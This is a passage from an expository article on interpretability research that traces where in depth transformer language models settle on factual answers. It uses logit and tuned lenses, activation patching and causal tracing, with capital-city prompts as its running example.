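# Where in Depth a Transformer Settles on a Factual Answer, and How Context Moves That Point

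## Reading an answer before the last layer

Given a stretch of text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each changing the model's internal state a little. The model computes its output only from the state after the last layer, but the earlier states are also lists of numbers that anyone with the model's weights can copy, decode or overwrite during a run. Researchers use that access to find the layer at which "Paris" first becomes readable and the layer after which the answer no longer changes. Because these methods need the weights, most of the evidence comes from models with published weights, and mostly from models with 14 billion parameters (learned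 numbers) or fewer.

### Tokens, layers and the final position

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, chooses from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Vocabularies differ between models. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The tools described here read one token at a time, so they show a long answer only through its first fragment.

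Each token becomes a vector, which then passes through the model's layers. In the largest GPT-2, the vector is 1,600 numbers long and there are 48 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, but only earlier ones. At the word "is", information about France can arrive only through attention. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attention moves and combines information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

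Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total at a position its residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the feed-forward block add there, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The state after the last layer, $h_L$, is therefore the original token vector plus everything that every layer added along the way. The model rescales this vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

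$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big)$$

The model makes a prediction at every position, but for "The capital of France is" only the one at the final position, "is", matters. The vector there starts out encoding little more than the word "is", and by the last layer it has to yield "Paris".

To write more than one token, the model appends its choice to the text and runs the whole stack of layers again. An answer can therefore settle at some layer within a single run, which is the subject here, or at some point in the text over many runs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studies the latter and finds that models writing out a chain of reasoning often reach a stable answer well before the chain ends.

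### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post that described a very simple experiment on GPT-2. Take the state after some intermediate layer, skip all the remaining layers, and apply the model's own final steps to it:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the logit lens (a logit is a score before softmax). Some accounts, including the survey by Barez and colleagues, describe it without the normalisation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) includes the normalisation, which is safer because without it the length of the vector would affect how concentrated the probabilities look.

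Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. The last state equals $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later additions, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero.

In GPT-2, the first layers sometimes decoded to nonsense and sometimes to shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. Later guesses were better, and the distribution was often close to its final form long before the last layer. Given only the "aut" of "autoregressive", some layers decoded to "oreceptor" before the model converged on "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, though the text continued with "billion". The post says the tool shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

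### When the layers use different coordinates

The logit lens assumes that the output matrix can decode the states of earlier layers, which the architecture does not guarantee. Training fits that matrix to the last layer's states, and an earlier layer might hold the same information in a different arrangement. nostalgebraist gives the example of a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector. The rotation would lose no information, but the output matrix would decode the intermediate states to gibberish.

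There are two reasons to think real transformers mostly avoid this. Every layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave the existing arrangement alone. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But this is only a tendency, and it varies by model. nostalgebraist later found that the lens extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo family. In the example that Belrose and colleagues plot for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, no interpretable predictions appear before layer 21. They also report trouble with BLOOM and OPT-125M, where in more than half the layers the top-ranked token was often just the input token. On the France prompt, a lens that failed this way would show "is" instead of "Paris".

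Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to two sources. The first is that later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the logit lens leaves out this constant. They found that the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items. They measured this bias by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the lens's average token probabilities and those of the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

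The second source is drift. In Pythia 12B, the statistical pattern of the states (which dimensions vary, and which vary together) differs more between layers that are farther apart. A handful of dimensions also have enormous variance at some depths but not others.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy is to learn a small correction for each layer and leave the model itself untouched:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

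The matrix $A_\ell$ re-expresses the state in the last layer's coordinates, and the vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average contribution of the missing layers. Together they form an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant. Training picks the map that minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$, averaged over many texts $x$:

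$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q_\ell(x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it is large when the lens gives low probability to a token that has high probability at the final layer.

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not it is correct, so if the model is going to answer "Lyon", training pushes the lens towards "Lyon". Belrose and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because training doesn't reward the lens for picking up facts that the model never learned. Each map starts as the identity, which is the same as a plain logit lens, and is then trained on ordinary text for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

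The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth plotted for the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. The team also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the state whose removal most altered the lens's readout, then removed those directions from the model itself. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens picks up features the model uses, but it comes from averages over general text and does not establish that any particular early readout of "Paris" is genuine.

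### Missing an answer, or anticipating one

The logit lens can miss information already present in a layer. In one experiment in nostalgebraist's post, GPT-2 correctly copied the word "plasma" from earlier in the same passage, but the word appeared in the readout only in the very last layers. The lens alone can't show whether attention copied the word that late or whether it arrived earlier in a form the output matrix could not decode.

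*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which the tuned lens makes an answer readable about six layers earlier than the logit lens does. When a model completes a passage that begins with "best of times", the components that promote "worst" are readable under the logit lens only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they are readable from layer 3, and a feed-forward unit at layer 5 decodes to "opposite".

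A lens would also produce an earlier date if it predicted the result of later computation instead of recovering hidden information. Suppose that at some middle layer the state at "is" encodes France and the request for a capital, but no layer has yet looked up Paris. Because the lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can learn that such states tend to lead to "Paris" and output that answer before the model has looked it up. Barez and colleagues warn of this problem, noting that the learned map may hide intermediate steps and give predictions that resemble the model's final output.

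An affine map might do a fair amount of the fact retrieval itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, cites a 2024 result by Hernandez and colleagues that linear maps on the representation of a subject such as France approximate the retrieval of its attributes well. Each of those maps was specific to one kind of fact, while a tuned lens uses a single map per layer for all text, so it should approximate retrieval more crudely.

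The tuned lens also appears to do more than reproduce the last layer's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested two Gemma 4 models on artificial sequences for which the ideal next-token probabilities are known. Lens readouts from early-to-middle layers were closer to the ideal than the model's final output. A lens trained only to imitate that output is unlikely to have beaten it unless the better prediction was already in the state. However, artificial sequences don't test factual associations such as France and Paris, so the lens could still be using the shortcut for stored facts.

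Some researchers therefore use other measurements alongside the tuned lens. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) treats its tuned-lens curves as estimates and compares them with logit-lens curves and with checks that do not use the final output as their reference. A layer number is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which lens produced it.

The newer "Jacobian lens" corrects the coordinates without training on the final distribution. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compute how a small change to the state at one layer would alter the last layer's states at the same and later positions. They average this effect over a thousand prompts and use the resulting matrix in place of the skipped layers. The lens reads out words that the model is disposed to produce now or later, so it is better suited to finding intermediate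 ideas than to finding the layer where the model settles on the next token. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers), and that earlier readouts are noisy.

### Swapping states between prompts

Even a perfect lens would show only what the state contains, and much of that has no bearing on the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures and asked whether a given object was present. Simple classifiers could recover details of the background objects, such as their colours and number, from the internal states with near-perfect accuracy, though the question was not about them.

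Activation patching tests what the later layers use. In Agarwal's version, the experimenter runs the prompt "The capital of Japan is" and saves the state at the final position after some layer. The experimenter then runs "The capital of France is", replaces the state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers proceed as normal. If the model now outputs "Tokyo", the transplanted state was enough to determine the answer from that layer on. If it still outputs "Paris", the later layers must have used information from other positions, most obviously the untouched word "France". Repeating the swap at different layers shows where the answer is settled without using a lens. In the four models Agarwal tested, the swap reliably produced the transplanted answer only in the later layers.

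## One capital city traced through the layers, and five ways to date the answer

In the summer of 2023, a LessWrong post called *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* traced the prompt "The capital of Germany is" through Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The author applied the plain logit lens at the final position, decoding the state after each layer and the separate outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The post numbers the layers from 0 to 31, so its layer 19 is the twentieth.

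### From "nt" to "Berlin"

After the first layer, the readout was "nt". According to the post, this is a guess from the word "is" alone, since "isn't" is so common in the training text. By layer 11, the readout included the city-related tokens "Metropol" and the Slavic word "град". By layer 14, the relevant context had appeared in English. "Berlin" appeared at layer 19, which the post describes as the point where the concepts of "capital" and "Germany" first combine. Its probability then rose from under 1% to 96% over layers 20 to 24. The remaining layers mostly adjusted the probabilities of other continuations, and the probability of "Berlin" fell somewhat.

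So the kind of answer, a city, was readable about eight layers before the particular city. That fits the model determining the kind of answer first and the specific answer second, but the trace can't establish that order, because the state at layer 12 might already have identified Berlin in a form that can't be read with the logit lens.

This result also comes from a single prompt, in a 2023 model that is now old and small. One reader commented that they could reproduce the post's numbers after fixing a mistake in their own code. That makes a decoding error less likely, but it doesn't show that other capitals or models behave the same way.

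In this trace, "Berlin" is first readable at layer 19, passes a probability of one half somewhere in layers 20 to 24, and is close to certain by layer 24. Any of these could reasonably count as the point where the model has its answer, and published work uses several definitions.

### Five dates for one answer

Write $p_\ell$ for the answer token's probability under a lens after layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ for its rank, where the most probable token has rank 1. Now take an invented model with ten layers and suppose the lens gives these readings for the correct token:

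| Layer | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Rank | below tenth | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five definitions of when the answer arrives give four different layers:

| Date | Definition | Layer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the top ten | smallest $\ell$ with $r_\ell \le 10$ | 5 |
| First ranked first | smallest $\ell$ with $r_\ell = 1$ | 6 |
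| Stays first | smallest $\ell$ with $r_m = 1$ for every $m$ from $\ell$ to the last layer | 8 |
| Stays above one half | smallest $\ell$ with $p_m > 0.5$ for every $m$ from $\ell$ to the last layer | 9 |
| Steepest rise | the $\ell$ with the largest $p_\ell - p_{\ell-1}$ | 9 |

The token ranks first at layer 6 but drops to second at layer 7, so it holds first place only from layer 8 onward. Its probability at layer 8 is still below one half. The probability rises most at layer 9, by 0.40, slightly more than the 0.37 rise at layer 8. Researchers with this same trace could therefore report the answer at anywhere from 50% to 90% of the model's depth.

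An emergence layer is the first layer where a token reaches a set rank, either the top ten or first place. The commitment layer is the layer from which the model's eventual answer stays in first place.

Four of the dates always follow the order of the table, although they can coincide. A token that ranks first is already in the top ten, and a token that stays first must have taken the lead. A token with more than half the probability has to rank first, because no other token can have as much. The steepest rise can come anywhere in this order.

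For "Berlin" in Llama-2-7B, the probability must rise most steeply in layers 20 to 24, since it was tiny before them and fell after them. The layer where "Berlin" first becomes the top token is harder to guess, because a token with less than 1% can rank first when a layer spreads probability thinly over Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary.

### Thresholds and scales

Entry into the top ten is good for finding when an answer first becomes a serious candidate. It is a poor guide to what the model would output, since at layer 5 of the example seven other tokens are more probable. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and using a top five instead moves the date from layer 5 to layer 6. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) dates emergence by the top ten and checks cut-offs from 1 to 100.

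One half is a less arbitrary threshold, because a token with a probability above one half must be the most likely one. But an answer can win with a probability of 0.3 and never reach that threshold, which leaves it without a date. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 gives a date of layer 8, and a threshold of 0.75 gives none, because the token's probability ends at 0.70. Threshold dates are most useful for studying how confident the model is, and not just which token it would choose.

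Dating the answer by its steepest rise requires no threshold, but the date depends on the scale. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretch differences near zero and one. In log-odds, the example's token gains 2.24 at layer 8 and 1.94 at layer 9, so the date moves from layer 9 to layer 8. The method also gives a date for every trace, even one that rises in small steps with no real jump.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use ranks instead of probabilities. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with four options and tracked where each model's final choice ranked among those options at each layer. They averaged that rank over 100 questions per dataset and looked for the layer where it improved most. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this was layer 25. On QASC, a set of questions that require combining facts, the average rank went from 2.31 before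 that layer to 1.04 after it.

For the average to jump that much, most of the questions must have settled at about the same depth. If each had jumped at a different layer, the average would slope down gently. The same method gives a much weaker result for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the steepest change came at layer 18 of 32, but the average rank only improved from 2.72 to 1.97, so for many questions the eventual choice was still not in the lead. The steepest layer is where the most change happens, but a good deal can remain undecided after it.

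Another way to date the answer is to track the whole distribution, not just one token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) defines a token's settling depth as the first layer at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the lens's distribution and the final one falls below a fixed threshold. With a strict threshold, the Berlin prompt would settle after layer 24, because the probabilities of the other continuations are still changing there even though "Berlin" is far ahead.

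### Temporary leads

The first layer at which the answer ranks first is easy to understand as a measure and needs no probability threshold, but the top-ranked token often changes in later layers. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B on passages from Wikipedia. After the first of the model's 32 layers, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language. By the last layer, other tokens had replaced about 80% of those early top-ranked tokens.

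This matters most when the answer is a common word. A model that will output "the" may rank it first at a very early layer simply because "the" is the best guess when little is known about the text. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average. A city name is unlikely to rank first for that reason, so seeing "Berlin" at rank 1 early is stronger evidence than seeing "the" there that the model has settled on its answer.

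A correct token can also rank first at one layer and lose that place by the last. *Darkness Visible* (2026) followed 204,800 tokens of text through a 12-layer model with a tuned lens. The actual next token never ranked first at any layer for 53% of them, and it ranked first at the last layer for 39%. For the remaining 8% or so, roughly one in six of the cases where it ever ranked first, it did so at an earlier layer but not at the last. These tokens come from ordinary text and mostly aren't facts, so the share for capitals could be quite different.

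Requiring the token to stay first removes the problem. This idea, called saturation, comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, "cow" ranks first and "dog" third before one feed-forward block. The block moves "dog" to first, where it stays until the last layer, and "cow" drops to fifth. Dating each token by when it first leads would place "cow" earlier than "dog", even though "cow" is not the output.

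In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) give a formal version. The top-ranked token at layer $\ell$ saturates there if it stays top-ranked at every later layer. In one of their examples from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" saturates at layer 44, "ball" settles into second place at layer 45, and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. They found that tokens generally tend to settle in order of rank, so the distribution keeps changing after the top token is fixed.

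The commitment layer has weaknesses too. We can identify it only after the run is over, because it depends on what every later layer does. A near-tie late in the model can also make an answer look as if it arrived late. If a rival in the ten-layer example had led by just 0.45 to 0.44 at layer 9 and the answer had recovered at layer 10, the commitment layer would have moved from 8 to 10.

Averages of this date can also mislead. Lioubashevski and colleagues kept only tokens that had saturated within the first 85% of the layers, so that enough layers remained to study. An average over such a sample would come out too early. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applied the same definition to generated text in six models, including gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, and found that tokens settle late in most of them. In five of the six, a small number of tokens settled very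 early, which made the mean earlier than the median.

The choice between the first lead and the lasting lead doesn't always change the conclusions. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each token crossed a given rank, and found the same broad pattern, with function words crossing in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But layer numbers from the two definitions aren't interchangeable.

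A date for "Berlin" describes one position in one prompt, because the same predicted word can settle at different layers in different positions. Lioubashevski and colleagues show two positions in the same passage at which GPT2-XL predicts "artist" as the next token. The prediction settled at layer 25 after the word "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".

### When other words would also do

A model can correctly continue the prompt "The capital of Germany is" without naming the city next, as in "The capital of Germany is located in the north-east of the country." *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* lists "a", "the", "one", "home" and "located" among the alternatives that appear in the later layers. If "located" outranks "Berlin" at some layer, that doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

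An extreme case comes from Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer but also passes text through a stack of layers. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer through such a model and found that capital cities levelled off at ranks 3 to 5 and never reached first place. At layer 33, the readout for capitals gave "located", "situated" and "location". The capitals therefore have a top-ten date but no first-lead or commitment date.

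One remedy is to rank the answer only against other cities, much as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank only the four options of each question. This excludes "the" and "located". But "Berlin" can then rank first among cities at a layer where it is fiftieth in the full vocabulary and the model would output something else.

The competitor can even be the same answer in another language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the right word was already readable, but its English version was more probable than the version in the prompt's language. The version in the prompt's language became more probable only in later layers. Dating the answer by the required token therefore gives too late a layer for when the model has the concept.

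That study used prompts with single-token answers. Longer answers are harder to date because a lens at the end of the prompt shows only the first token. Gupta and colleagues, for example, give "Washington D.C." as five tokens: "Washington", "D", a full stop, "C" and another full stop. The first token is often enough to identify the answer, but not always. For "The capital of India is", it may be "New", which would also begin "New York", so a high rank for "New" is weaker evidence for New Delhi than a high rank for "Berlin" is for Berlin. The other tokens come from later runs of the model and have to be dated separately. Gao also tracks only the first token, so the dates from *MechLens* apply only to the beginning of an answer.

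### Settled on the wrong answer

All five definitions work for any token, so a researcher has to decide which token to follow. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". "Sydney" has a commitment layer, perhaps well before the final layer. "Canberra" may have entered the top ten or even ranked first for a few layers, but it has no commitment layer because it isn't first at the final layer.

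Geva and colleagues and Lioubashevski and colleagues define saturation by the token the model finally ranks first, whether or not that token is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top tokens tended to become fixed in order of rank even in a GPT2-XL with random weights. Gao instead tracks the correct answer. This suits the question of when a true fact becomes visible, but it doesn't distinguish late answers from answers the model never gives.

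A model can settle about as firmly on questions it mostly gets wrong as on questions it mostly gets right. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the option Qwen3-4B would eventually choose had an average rank of 1.05 after layer 25, so it was already in first place in nearly every case. Only 40% of the leading options were correct at that point, and 41% at the end. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the average rank after the same layer was 1.01 and the accuracy was 87%.

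Many studies of factual recall keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Gupta and colleagues do this because telling factual errors apart from other continuations takes extra work. Given "The capital of USA is", a model may continue with "Washington D.C.", "New York", or "the best city in the world". Only "New York" is a factual error, since the last continuation doesn't attempt to name the capital. For a separate comparison, they used another model, Gemini 2.5, as the judge. Filtering gives cleaner dates, but those dates describe successful recall and may not apply to mistakes.

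Some evidence suggests that mistakes settle later. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) compared correct and incorrect answers under the logit lens and found that correct ones were determined earlier, while wrong ones became readable only in about the last two layers. If this held generally, a late date would be a useful warning of an error. But an early commitment layer doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the SuperGPQA result, Qwen3-4B ranked its wrong choices first with about ten layers still to run, although choosing among four labelled options is a different task from producing a name from memory.

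The correct answer can also lead at an intermediate layer and then lose that lead by the last one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies wrong answers for which the first token of the correct answer was readable at intermediate layers. Llama-3.1-8B may show a hint of the same effect on SuperGPQA, where the leading option was correct for 41 of 100 questions at layer 23 but for only 32 at the last layer, nine layers later. With so small a sample, the difference could partly be chance.

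## How the country and the requested relation reach the final position

In "The capital of Germany is", only attention can bring information about the country to "is". If it never did, the model would compute the same final state there whether the country was Germany, France or Japan. So the answer can't appear at the final position, except by chance, until attention has moved some information about the country there.

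The model processes all positions in parallel, so the layers before that transfer are already processing "Germany" while the vector at "is" has yet to receive the country. Attention could then move only the country's identity, several facts about it, or "Berlin" itself. What it moves affects the depth at which the model settles on an answer, because if it moves only the identity, later layers still have to find the capital.

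Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided factual recall into three steps. First, the model builds up facts at the subject position (the token or tokens naming what the fact is about). Then the relation, meaning the kind of fact requested, reaches the final position. Finally, attention extracts the matching fact from the subject position. They studied the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, both now several generations old. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

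### Facts build up at the subject position

A name can span several tokens, and only the last one can draw on the whole name. The team decoded the state at that token with a form of the logit lens and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 were mostly generic, such as "Jr" and "senior", but by layer 35 they included "NHL" and "Rangers".

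To measure this, they counted how many of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The measure is loose because each subject had over 1,000 candidate tokens on average, and a token only had to occur near the subject's name to count. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the readout consisted of true facts.

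The team then set the output of ten consecutive feed-forward blocks at this position to zero. Doing this in the early layers of GPT-2 cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Removing the attention outputs instead cut it by less than 30%. They call the process subject enrichment, and in these two models mainly the early feed-forward blocks carry it out.

### The relation arrives before the subject

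To find out when information reaches the final position, the team blocked attention between chosen positions. Each attention layer contains many heads, which work side by side. Leaving out normalisation, one head adds this to the vector at position $i$:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,W_{VO}\,h_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$, and the matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head passes on. Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight $w_{ij}$ zero, so nothing passes directly from $j$ to $i$ through that head. The experiment did this for every head in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because if only one layer were blocked, the same information could pass through a neighbouring one.

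Blocking the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. In GPT-2, blocking the relation at only one layer made no significant difference, which suggests that the model moves this information to the final position over several layers. Within the subject, the last token of the name mattered most, and blocking only the other tokens usually left the prediction intact.

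These effects are partly overstated, because blocking attention to the first token of the prompt does substantial damage in GPT-like models, whatever that token is. In the Germany prompt it is "The", which counts as part of the relation here. When the team left the first position unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%, and in GPT-J the loss from blocking the relation around layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to under 5%. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained, so the evidence for the order of the transfers is stronger than the evidence for how much each one matters.

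The method can also miss indirect routes. In "The capital of Germany is", the "Germany" position can attend to "capital", so some information about the requested relation could reach "is" through "Germany" even when the direct path from "capital" is blocked.

The order fits the trace of Llama-2-7B, where city-related tokens became readable about eight layers before "Berlin". Agarwal later measured the gap between relation and entity by patching the final position.

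### Attention picks out the answer

Once the relation has reached the final position, the vector there can help the heads in later layers select the right kind of fact. Geva and colleagues tested whether attention then brings over the answer itself. They decoded each attention layer's output separately and checked whether its top token matched the model's final prediction. It matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. For feed-forward blocks at the final position, the figures were 31.3% and 41%.

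In the cases where the answer ranked first in GPT-2's attention output, its average rank at the subject position was about 1,000. The attention heads had therefore promoted one fact about the subject, such as "Berlin" for "Germany", over many others, rather than copying a token that already ranked first.

Extraction also depended on the earlier build-up of facts. Giving later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer reduced the rate of extraction by up to 50%. Doing the same with the relation words had a weaker effect, so the model seems to finish processing those words quite early.

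Some heads store associations in their own weights. For about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the team found a head whose matrix maps a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. One head in layer 36 pairs "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo". This analysis only approximates what the head does in a real run, because it applies the matrix to plain token vectors, while the head receives states that many earlier layers have changed.

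### Causal tracing and its early peak

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had tested which internal states matter for a fact in the same 48-layer GPT-2. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The experimenter saves every state. The second run adds random noise to the token vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one saved state, at one position and one layer. The effect of that state is the probability it recovers for the right answer $o$:

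$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that position recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. A second group of influential states lay at the final position in the last layers, where attention mattered more.

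Layer 15 is less than a third of the way through the model, much earlier than where other methods find the answer at the final position. Causal tracing can point to an earlier layer because it measures how much a state contributes to the output, and a state can contribute long before the model has selected the answer. In the Space Needle prompt, the subject comes first and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the end of "Space Needle" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its architect. That state can contain the fact that the tower is in Seattle, but the model can't yet have selected that fact as the answer.

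The peak also falls in the middle layers because a state restored at the subject position near the last layer comes too late for the remaining heads to make much use of it, while one restored at the first layer corrects only the last token of the name and leaves the other tokens noisy.

In "The capital of Germany is", the word "capital" comes before the country, so the model could look up Berlin while processing "Germany". Geva and colleagues compared prompts that put the relation before the subject with prompts that put it after, and found that subject information passed to the final position in the same range of layers. This is some evidence that the model uses a similar route for both orders, though it doesn't rule out an early lookup for particular facts.

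Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies them to the final token. The 2023 experiments support this general flow, but they suggest a larger role for the early feed-forward layers and show that attention selects a fact instead of just copying what is there.

Causal tracing is weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact. As Geva and colleagues point out, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in places other than where such methods locate it. As that paper notes, tracing also often restores several neighbouring layers together, so a peak in a tracing plot marks a range of layers.

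### Subject enrichment in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. These included GPT models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on the full model's output. For each model, they used 100 facts that it answered correctly.

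The Llama models mostly resembled GPT-2, with strong effects from early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on feed-forward blocks to recall facts.

Their own results are mixed on this. In one test they restored a clean state but held either the attention or the feed-forward output at its noisy value, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared. They did this at the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated:

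| Model | Recovery lost with feed-forward held | Recovery lost with attention held |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

By this test, Qwen depends on feed-forward blocks about as heavily as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore set attention outputs to zero at the last subject token across five consecutive layers. Doing this in the early layers clearly reduced the share of subject-related tokens in the readout in most of the Qwen models.

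That result doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because early attention also gives the last token of a name information about the tokens before it. Without that information, a feed-forward block can't look up "Space Needle" from its final fragment. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also found a strong effect from the earliest attention layers at the last subject token in GPT-J. It attributed the effect to the model recognising the name and joining its parts, and found that holding attention at its noisy value barely changed the results.

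So early attention effects aren't unique to Qwen, and the finding that feed-forward blocks enrich the subject seems to hold fairly well in the newer models. Choe and colleagues concentrate on the last subject token, so their results are less informative about the order in which the relation and subject reach the final position.

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

Capital cities have a special place in this literature because *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that simple arithmetic on learned word vectors could solve analogies. If you subtract the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and add the result to the vector for "Italy", you get a vector close to the one for "Rome". The difference between the "Paris" and "France" vectors works roughly as a "capital of" direction that applies to other countries.

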